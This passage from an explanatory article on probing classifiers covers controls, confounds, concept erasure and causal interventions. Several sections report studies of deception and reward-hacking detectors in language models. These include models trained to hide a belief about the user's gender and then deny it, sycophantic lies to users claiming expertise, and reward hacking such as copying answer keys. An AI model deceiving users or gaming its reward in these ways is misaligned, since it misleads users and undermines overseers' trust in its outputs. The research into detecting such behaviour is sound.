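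Braun cites Das and colleagues, who showed that classifiers with no access to the model did well on several date-split collections. An earlier contamination probe by Liu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.698 on one of these collections. It reached only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that had deliberately been given some test questions once or twice, when those questions and the others came from the same source.

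Braun therefore requires the probe to beat both a control task with randomized labels and the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the sets. The sets should also be interchangeable, so that someone who saw only the texts could do no better than guess which set each came from. For X-rays, a surface classifier might use image size, brightness and scanner type. If it predicted race as well as the probe did, the probe's score would be weak evidence of what the disease model encodes.

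Subtracting a baseline adds the baseline's own error to the result. Braun's one apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for uncertainty in the correction, and he reported no contamination. Similarly, if the real and control scores each have an independent standard error of 0.02, selectivity, which is the difference between them, has a standard error of about 0.028.

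### What a study has to report

A probing study must at least report its score on held-out data with a margin of error, the share of each class, the number of features, and the number of independent cases (patients, not images). It must also describe the probe, explain how the researchers chose its settings and the layer, and state which overlaps between the training and test sets they prevented. To support any claim about the model, it also needs scores on the same split with randomized labels, with an untrained network, and from a classifier that sees only the raw input or its surface features.

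Suppose the probe for race, which had an AUROC of 0.80, scored 0.51 with randomized labels and 0.72 on an untrained network, and a classifier that used only brightness, image size and scanner type scored 0.79. Race would be linearly decodable from the embedding, but there would be little reason to think that the model had learned anything about race beyond its correlation with how the hospitals took their X-rays.

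## Whether the probe has found the concept or something that accompanies it

A probe can outperform controls that use random labels, an untrained network or only surface features, and still detect something other than the property it was meant to find. When a researcher trains a probe for truthfulness, for example, the labels are the only information about truthfulness used in the fitting. If another property coincides with those labels in the training data, relying on it lowers the loss just as relying on truthfulness would.

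### Two properties that coincide in training

Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each statement. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if it is long and −2 if it is short. A researcher takes true statements from an encyclopedia and false ones from a quiz, and all the true ones are long and all the false ones short. The training set then contains only the activations (1, 2), labeled "true", and (−1, −2), labeled "false".

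If logistic regression starts from weights of zero, every step adds a multiple of (1, 2) to them, because each weight changes in proportion to the number it multiplies. The probe therefore gives length twice the weight of truth. With the weights (1, 2) and no bias, the scores are:

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True, long | (1, 2) | 5 |
| True, short | (1, −2) | −3 |
| False, long | (−1, 2) | 3 |
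| False, short | (−1, −2) | −5 |

On held-out statements from the same two sources, the AUROC is 1.0. It falls to 0.75 on a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds, and to 0 on one with only short true statements and long false ones. A result far below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5, because it means that the probe tracks something that goes with the opposite label in the new data. A control task would not reveal the problem, because a probe with two weights can memorize almost nothing, so its selectivity would look excellent.

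The researcher can fix this by adding equal numbers of short true statements and long false ones to the training set, so that the best weight for length is zero.

### How researchers build truth and deception probes

Probes for truthfulness and deception in language models are hard to interpret because so many other properties accompany these concepts. The simplest training sets are true and false statements about topics such as the locations of cities. Marks and Tegmark used such statements in both affirmative and negated forms.

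Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead kept the statement constant and varied the instruction (described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. Both continue with the same reply, such as a fact about the blue whale. The researchers discard the activations of the reply's last five tokens so that the probe cannot use whether the finished statement is true. The label records only which instruction the prompt contained, and the researchers hope that this corresponds to an intention to deceive.

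Another method is to ask the model afterwards whether it lied. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) told models to answer questions about cities either honestly or falsely, then asked the follow-up question and fitted a probe to the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". Some prompts told the model to confess and others to deny the lie, so the answer alone did not reveal the label.

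### What "true" could mean

A truth probe may track whether a statement is true in the world, or whether the model would say it if it had no reason to say anything else. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that a probe might also track whether the statement is commonly believed, or whether a person in the text believes it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a "neither" category for statements that the model's knowledge does not sufficiently support or contradict. A probe with only two labels has to classify these statements as true or false.

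Calling an answer a lie also requires a claim about what the model believes. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, as Cooney and colleagues point out. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give several reasons to doubt such labels. A model that plays a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have acquired a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier one may be honest.

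### Medical questions in other styles and from other exams

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured how well truth probes transfer when one thing changes at a time. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, with its correct answer and a wrong one. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. For each of four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they fitted probes to textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100.

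The average AUROC on new questions in textbook style was 0.775. It changed as follows:

| What changed | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | −0.031 |
| Writing style | −0.095 |
| Exam: MMLU-medical | −0.12 |
| Exam: MedMCQA | −0.21 |

On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams, the AUROC was only between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.559 against 0.561), so the question format was not the cause. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the way the exam's writers constructed the wrong answers. If that is right, the probe had partly learned what a wrong answer looks like in MedQA.

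The difference between style and exam is less certain than the table suggests. Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style, but kept the layer fixed when they changed the exam. With other ways of choosing the layer, the loss from style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160, and the highest value is greater than the loss on MMLU-medical.

Their prompt asked the model whether the answer was correct, and the probe read the activation just before the model replied. In the two larger models, the model's own probability of replying "Yes" ranked the answers about as well as the probe did. The probe may therefore have read the model's assessment of the answer rather than its actual correctness, although similar AUROCs don't prove that the two made the same mistakes. In the smaller models, the probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher. This doesn't necessarily mean that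 the models encoded correct answers that their replies didn't reflect. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes often do better simply because their scores for uncertain answers are better calibrated.

### Long prompts and trained lies

A probe can transfer poorly even when it has found the right property. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on short prompts. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of short requests for help with cyberattacks and 99.13% of long ones. When they replaced the mean with the highest value of a moving average, the linear probe missed 1.73% of the long ones. The direction still responded to the long requests, but averaging over the whole prompt had hidden the response.

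The moving average also raised more false alarms. The share of harmless long prompts that the probe flagged rose from 0.5% to 13.55%, and the share of harmless conversations about cybersecurity rose from 8.20% to 75.41%. One would expect this if the direction responded partly to the topic of security and not only to harmful requests. A nonlinear probe that averaged over short windows did better. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed 3.03% of the long harmful requests and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts.

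Cooney and colleagues tested deception probes on a different kind of change. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen language models to conceal something. One acted on a hidden belief that the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked for such beliefs in the model's written reasoning.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a probe detects and the share of honest answers it accepts. For a probe based on honest and deceptive instructions, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies the model was prompted to tell to 0.52 on lies it was trained to tell. For the follow-up probe, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores.

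Cooney and colleagues then put the instructions about the user's gender in the prompt instead of training the model on them. The follow-up probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85, which suggests that the training had caused its loss of accuracy. The other probe stayed near 0.5, so it detected this kind of lie poorly even without the training.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

The performance of probes based on pairs of instructions depends mostly on how the instructions are worded. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the choice of factual statements 2.5%.

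A probe trained with the usual pair of instructions had an AUROC of 0.374 on a test in which models misstate facts they know, while one trained with a pair about dishonesty under pressure had 0.697. Across ten test sets, the usual pair averaged 0.689 and the best single pair 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but this required knowing the test results. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes several forms, each of which needs its own probe. The results would also fit a less favourable explanation, that each probe tracks features of its own instructions that happen to recur in some test sets.

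Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for whether a language model represents that it is being tested. The usual method computes a difference-of-means direction from prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, giving 36 pairs, and used the same tasks with all of them. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

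Other researchers had used such probes to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël found that the correlation between model size and probe score across four Qwen2.5 models ranged from −0.988 to 0.939, depending only on the wording. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the sign also depended on the wording in two other model families. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

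The test set was also flawed, because its "test" examples were artificial multiple-choice questions while its "ordinary use" examples were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël concludes only that a score from a single pair of prompts is poor evidence about the model, not that models cannot represent being tested.

### Reward hacking

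Reward hacking means earning a high score through a loophole, such as copying the answer key, without doing the task as intended. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire report it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks. They computed a difference-of-means direction from simple artificial code examples. They report that their probes work well beyond the training data and catch cases that a second language model misses when it reads the first model's reasoning.

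To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the web texts that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another was about an image program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These texts have little in common with the code examples, so the direction probably reflects more than a quirk of the training set.

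But both texts are about cheating, so they do not show whether the direction distinguishes a model that cheats from one that discusses cheating. A stronger test would compare honest solutions that mention loopholes with hacks that do not mention them. The topic of cheating would then appear with the wrong label, as length did for short true statements and long false ones.

### Predicting activations from known features

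An ordinary probe predicts one property from the activations, so its results do not show how much each of several overlapping properties contributes to them. The encoding probe, which Shen, Bentum and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Decodability* (2026), works in the other direction. It uses linear regression with a penalty on large weights to predict the activations from a set of known features. Its error is the unexplained variance:

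UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_tot is the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their mean, and SS_res is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The researchers then remove one feature, refit the probe, and measure how much UV rises. The increase is that feature's contribution beyond what the other features explain.

Suppose the example with truth and length contains equal numbers of all four kinds of statement. Each activation contributes 1² + 2² = 5 to SS_tot. With both features, the prediction is perfect and UV is 0. Without truth, a squared error of 1 remains for each statement, so UV is 1/5 = 0.2. Without length, the squared error is 4 and UV is 0.8. Ordinary probes fitted to this balanced set would predict both properties perfectly, although length accounts for four times as much of the variance as truth.

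In the original training set, where all true statements were long, removing either feature would leave UV at 0, because the other predicts it exactly. The encoding probe can therefore compare features that partly overlap, but not ones that always coincide.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to wav2vec2, a speech-processing network. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But removing the phonetic features raised UV more than removing the speaker's identity did. In a version of the network that they trained to recognize speakers, the top layers represented almost nothing but the speaker, although ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds there better than a simple baseline.

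The method also helps separate grammar from word identity, since a word's grammatical category can often be predicted from the word itself. In BERT and in the speech networks, removing grammatical features raised UV even when the probe still had features for the words, so grammar explained some variation that the word features did not. The comparison is limited because a feature set with more numbers or richer information can explain more variance. A feature can also explain a large share of the variance without the model using it.

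### The case for trusting truth probes

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that truth probes find something general. They wrote statements that were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic or within a work of fiction, and added statements about ethical and unethical behaviour. In the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3, probes trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others. Statements about triangles, Frodo's ring and honesty towards a jury have few words or topics in common, so shared words or topics are unlikely to explain the transfer.

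The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Ying and colleagues argue that a general direction can exist even if training on one kind of data fails to find it. A probe trained on all their data sets combined did well on each. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to probes fitting features specific to one task as well as those shared by lying and sycophancy. Transfer in a Gemma model reached an AUROC of 0.83 when the activations were reduced to a smaller set of shared dimensions.

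### The case against, and a test

The joint probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind of data on which Ying and colleagues tested it, so its success does not show how well it would do on a new kind. A more basic objection is that true statements are usually also more likely and more coherent than false ones, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track these properties instead of belief. If the properties accompany truth in both the training and the test data, good transfer cannot rule out that a probe is tracking them.

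The way to decide between these views is to test probes where truth and its usual companions disagree, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They defined a model's "default belief" as the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant, and counted any contradiction of it as a lie, even in role-play. They then built three test sets:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains examples with wrong answers and a rule that rewards them, so a false answer becomes more likely than the true one.
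- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them. For 7 + 6, the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

They also collected answers from models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the main test, both the true and the false answer followed the character's prompt, so the prompt could not give away the label. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B:

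| Training data of the probe | Characters | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question about lying | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
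| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All four earlier probes in the table scored far below 0.5 on compliance. They gave higher truth scores to answers in the requested format, even though those answers were wrong. The same four had scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on the characters when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. Two of them had apparently relied on the prompt or on something else that changed with it.

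The new probe is also linear and differs mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer falsely, and labelled each possible answer as correct or incorrect. This has the same effect as adding short true statements and long false ones to the earlier example. The perfect scores on the three test sets are unsurprising, because the new training data was designed to separate truth from likelihood and compliance. The score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because no characters appeared in the training data.

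These results support the sceptics' doubts about most existing probes, but they also show that a linear probe can track truth through several changes that made the others fail. Passing the three tests is not enough to show that a probe tracks truth, however. In another model, Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the characters, so it must have tracked some further, unidentified property.

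The tests also cannot distinguish truth from the model's default belief, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. Distinguishing them would require questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

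## Information that is encoded and information that is used

Even a probe that tracks exactly the right property does not show what the model does with it. A layer encodes a property if some stated kind of probe can recover it from the activations. The model uses the property if changing this information in the activations, and nothing else, changes the prediction. Whether the prediction changes depends on the part of the network after that layer, which the probe does not involve.

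A model can use only information that it encodes in some form. But it may use information that a linear probe fails to recover, because its later layers are nonlinear and may be able to extract it.

### One axis for disease and one for the attribute

Suppose the last layer before the output produces two numbers for each X-ray. The first is 1 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not. The second is 1 for one group of patients and −1 for the other. A probe with the weights (0, 1) identifies the group perfectly. Two models share this layer but have different output weights:

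| Activation | Score with weights (2, 0) | Score with weights (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, group 1 (1, 1) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Disease, group −1 (1, −1) | 2 | 1.5 |
| No disease, group 1 (−1, 1) | −2 | −1.5 |
| No disease, group −1 (−1, −1) | −2 | −2.5 |

The first model ignores the attribute. In the second, changing the attribute from −1 to 1 raises the score by 1, which increases a sick patient's predicted probability of disease from 0.82 to 0.92. The probe gives the same result for both models because their activations are identical.

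Comparing the groups' average scores would not show whether a model uses the group, either. If 75% of group 1 and 25% of group −1 have the disease, the first model's average scores are 1 and −1, although it ignores the group. Researchers need to know how one patient's score would change if only the group changed. Here the output weights show this directly. An earlier layer is followed by many nonlinear steps, so researchers have to alter its activations and run the rest of the network.

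### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode only what helps with their task. The models classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They trained some models only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They trained others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

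The researchers then trained probes with one hidden layer to identify tense in other sentences, where guessing would be 50% accurate. For a simple model that added up word embeddings, the probe was 82.2% accurate after past-tense training and 82.4% accurate after mixed training. For three recurrent networks, accuracy was only 0.1 to 2 percentage points lower after past-tense training than after mixed training.

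Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings and the full training set, accuracy in the simple model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. The remaining accuracy again depended little on whether the information was useful, since past-tense and mixed training both gave about 61%.

In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. Smaller networks encoded it less clearly but did the task equally well, which suggests that irrelevant information persists when a network has more capacity than the task requires.

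These experiments show that a property can be decodable without being useful for the task, but the models' outputs may still have depended on it. Training only on past-tense sentences does not penalize a model whose output depends on tense, so a present-tense sentence might still have changed its answer.

### Projecting out a direction

Concept erasure offers a more direct test. Researchers alter the activations so that a stated class of classifiers can no longer decode the property, then check whether the output changes. The simplest version fits a linear probe, scales its weight vector to length one, and subtracts each activation's component along that vector u:

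h′ = h − (u · h)u

Every altered activation has u · h′ = 0, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. In the X-ray example, u is (0, 1), and the activation (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). The first model's score stays at 2, while the second model's rises from 1.5 to 2. The test therefore distinguishes the two models, which a probe could not do.

One projection is often not enough to remove the information about a property. An example is the four activations used earlier to show the weakness of the difference-of-means method: (6, 5) and (−4, −5) with the property, and (4, 5) and (−6, −5) without it. Projecting out the direction (1, −1), which separates the two groups, leaves (5.5, 5.5) and (−4.5, −4.5) with the property, and (4.5, 4.5) and (−5.5, −5.5) without it. A new probe with the weights (1, 1) still achieves an AUROC of 0.75.

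Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, repeats the procedure. After each projection, it fits a new probe to the resulting activations and projects out that probe's direction too, until no linear classifier does better than always choosing the most common class. In the example, the second round turns every activation into (0, 0), which removes the property along with all other information. Real activations have more dimensions, but every round still removes some of them.

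### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. They erased one property at a time from its final activations. In their first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any erasure. Because almost any alteration can do harm, they also measured the effect of removing the same number of random directions:

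| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
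| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only about 0.09, although six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated.

Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word BERT had to predict, its accuracy was 57.7% before they erased anything. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

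The errors after erasing the 12 tags are better evidence than the overall drop in accuracy that BERT used the tags. When BERT had to predict hidden words, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". General damage to the activations would not obviously produce this pattern, but the pattern makes sense if BERT had used the tags to recognize where a function word belonged.

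The results for the first two properties are weaker. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and found that random removal did more harm than INLP for both grammatical relations and the 45 tags. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this is no evidence that BERT used either property.

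### LEACE and the condition for linear erasure

INLP removes so many directions because it searches for them one probe at a time. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that the goal only requires the average activation to be the same for every class. This condition is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower average loss than a constant guess, for all convex losses, including cross-entropy.

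If all classes have the same average activation, a linear classifier can't achieve a lower average loss, for any convex loss, than one that gives every input the score of that average activation. This is because a linear classifier's average score within a class equals its score for the class's average activation, and with a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least as large as the loss at the average score.

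If the average activations of two classes differ, a linear probe can improve on a constant guess. A probe with zero weights can make the best constant guess by using its bias to give everyone the probability p, the share of class 1. For an example with activations h and label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (p − y)h. Its average over the data is p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class averages of h. This is not zero, so a small gradient descent step lowers the loss.

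The most direct way to equalize two class averages is to project out the difference between them. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one such "mean projection" guarded against linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP and changed the remaining information less. In the example with four activations, the difference is (2, 0), so mean projection sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, 5) and (0, −5) in both classes.

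LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves the same equality with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It works in three steps:

1. Transform the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and their numbers are uncorrelated ("whitening").
2. Project out the directions along which the class averages differ.
3. Reverse the whitening.

For two classes, these steps amount to

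h′ = h − δ × (w · (h − μ)) / (w · δ)

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the class averages, and w = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector w determines how much to subtract, and δ determines the direction in which to subtract it. In the example, w is proportional to (1, −1), so LEACE turns (6, 5) into (5, 5) and (−4, −5) into (−5, −5). The activations without the property become (5, 5) and (−5, −5) as well. Each activation moves by only 1, whereas mean projection moved them by 4 or 6.

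The guarantee covers average loss and does not necessarily extend to other measures of performance, such as accuracy. If one class has the scores 1, 1 and −2 and the other −1, −1 and 2, both averages are zero, but a threshold of zero still classifies four of the six cases correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the erasure. Researchers therefore still have to test the erasure on new data.

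More precise erasure changed the results of amnesic probing considerably. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured BERT's word accuracy, again 94.1% before erasure:

| Method | Grammatical relation | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random control for mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
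| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random control for LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Erasing each property with mean projection or LEACE did more harm than removing random directions, which strengthened the evidence that BERT uses these properties. But the properties also appeared less important than they had with INLP. Erasing the 12 tags lowered performance by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE.

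The choice of erasure method can also change where in the network a property seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues used two methods, INLP and LEACE, to erase part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE, which removed only 17, did the most harm at layer 11.

### Correlated information

An erasure experiment assumes that the procedure removes the whole property and nothing else, and that the rest of the network can process the altered activations normally. When the property is correlated with the task, the procedure can easily remove other information too.

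The X-ray model with the output weights (2, 0) ignores the attribute. If the two groups are equally large, but 87.5% of group 1 and 12.5% of group −1 have the disease, the group averages differ by (1.5, 2), partly along the disease axis. LEACE then turns each activation (x, y) into (x − 0.75y, 0). Before the erasure, every sick patient had a score of 2. Afterwards, sick patients in group 1 score 0.5 and those in group −1 score 3.5. A researcher who saw this change would wrongly conclude that the model had used the attribute.

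Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP can fail in a similar way even under favourable conditions. Even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, a probe may also give weight to task features because they help it separate the hardest cases by a wider margin. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages the task features. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a drop in task accuracy after erasure is unreliable evidence that the model used the property.

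The random-direction control does not solve this problem, because random directions rarely align with the disease axis. Erasing the attribute would therefore harm performance more than erasing a random direction, even if the model ignored the attribute.

Elazar and colleagues' second control gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains the layers after the erasure. If performance recovers, they take this as evidence that the missing property accounts for the damage. But in the X-ray example, a retrained output could recover the disease signal exactly by adding 0.75 times the group label to the remaining number. The control would then wrongly suggest that the model had used the attribute. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that labels can compensate for the loss of other information in this way.

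A better remedy is to erase only the group differences among cases with the same task label. In the example, the groups then differ only by (0, 2), so erasure turns (x, y) into (x, 0), and the model's score correctly stays the same. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from biographies, they used a version of this idea, fitting each probe to people from a single profession. He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that equalizes the group averages within each task label.

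He and his colleagues also proved that ordinary linear erasure cannot avoid the problem. If the task label and the attribute are binary and associated, the erasure must either destroy all linear information about the task or leave the attribute linearly decodable among cases with the same task label. In the example, after LEACE the number is 0.25 for sick patients in group 1 and 1.75 for those in group −1, so it identifies a sick patient's group perfectly.

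### Nonlinear traces

An erasure can also remove too little. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender from word embeddings, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still identify gender with 85.0% accuracy. So if a deep network's output does not change after linear erasure, the network may still be using nonlinear information about the property that the erasure left behind.

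Later layers can make an erased property linearly decodable again. In the experiment with visible words, Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, and probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

One reply is to erase nonlinear information too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that projects activations using the gradients of a neural classifier instead of a linear probe's weights. But a method that blocks one kind of nonlinear classifier may not block others. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method could block every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, because the property could be present in encrypted form.

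The objection is weaker at the last layer. If the output is a weighted sum of the activations after erasure, LEACE makes the average output the same in every group on the data used to fit the erasure. Individual outputs can still depend on the attribute, as in the X-ray example.

Belrose and colleagues also tried "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn so that later layers cannot recover information erased from earlier ones. They erased part-of-speech information from several language models and measured the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

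Scrubbing raised Pythia 12B's loss from 0.62 to 3.20. A baseline that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66, so the scrubbed model did worse than one that ignores context entirely. Missing grammatical information alone can hardly explain this. Scrubbing probably also produced activations that the later layers could not process properly.

### Swapping and shifting activations

Researchers can also change a property's value instead of removing it, using a shift, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Adding (0, 2) to the X-ray activation (1, −1) gives (1, 1). This raises the score by 1 if the output weights are (2, 0.5) and leaves it unchanged if they are (2, 0). Nanda and colleagues used shifts to change the encoded state of squares on the Othello board.

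A swap, also called patching, takes the new value from another input. The researcher runs the model on both inputs and replaces the first activation's component along a unit vector u with the second's:

h′ = h₁ + (u · h₂ − u · h₁)u

Swapping a property's encoded value tests a more specific prediction than erasing it, because the output should change as it would if the property really had the new value. An arbitrary disruption is unlikely to produce the right answer for the new value repeatedly.

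Researchers can also switch off the internal components that contribute to a probe's score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* for a toxicity probe on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Switching off components that contributed to the probe but not to the next token lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Switching off components that contributed only to the next token changed the most likely next token every time but left the probe's score at 101.8.

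Palit and colleagues had sorted the components by what they influenced, so some separation was to be expected. When they switched off the components that contributed to both the probe's score and the next token, the score fell to 36.5 and the next token changed in 38% of cases. The model therefore had some components that affected only the probe's score and others that affected both.

### Unnatural activations

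A swap along one direction can produce a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Suppose a layer produces three numbers, x for disease and y and z for the attribute, with y and z always equal. The output is

2x + 5 × max(0, y − z − 1)

For every real input, y − z is 0, so the second term is zero and the attribute does not affect the score. If a researcher changes only y, from −1 to 1, then y − z becomes 2 and the score rises by 5. The rise comes from a pathway that no real input activates, so the experiment would wrongly suggest that the model uses the attribute.

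Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention move activations away from their natural distribution. They call this shift "harmless" if it doesn't affect the later layers and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. Makelov and colleagues had earlier constructed a pernicious case, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often such cases arise in practice, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes.

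Researchers often defend an intervention by showing that the altered activations stay within the normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the length of each activation after intervention was between 0.91 and 1.10 times its original value. Natural activations at the same position varied by about as much. This suggests that the interventions caused no large disruptions, but a check on length would not detect (x, 1, −1) in the example above, which has exactly the same length as a natural activation.

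In the same study, interventions at several positions in the text changed activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position affected the model's stated confidence. This is a stronger argument because general disruption would not explain the difference.

### Causal tests that prove too much

Swaps along a single direction may miss properties that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Researchers can instead learn a reversible map from the activation to new variables, swap one of those variables, and map the result back. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop the theory behind this approach in *Causal Abstraction*. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if intervening on a variable in the algorithm has an effect corresponding to that of intervening on the matching variable in the network.

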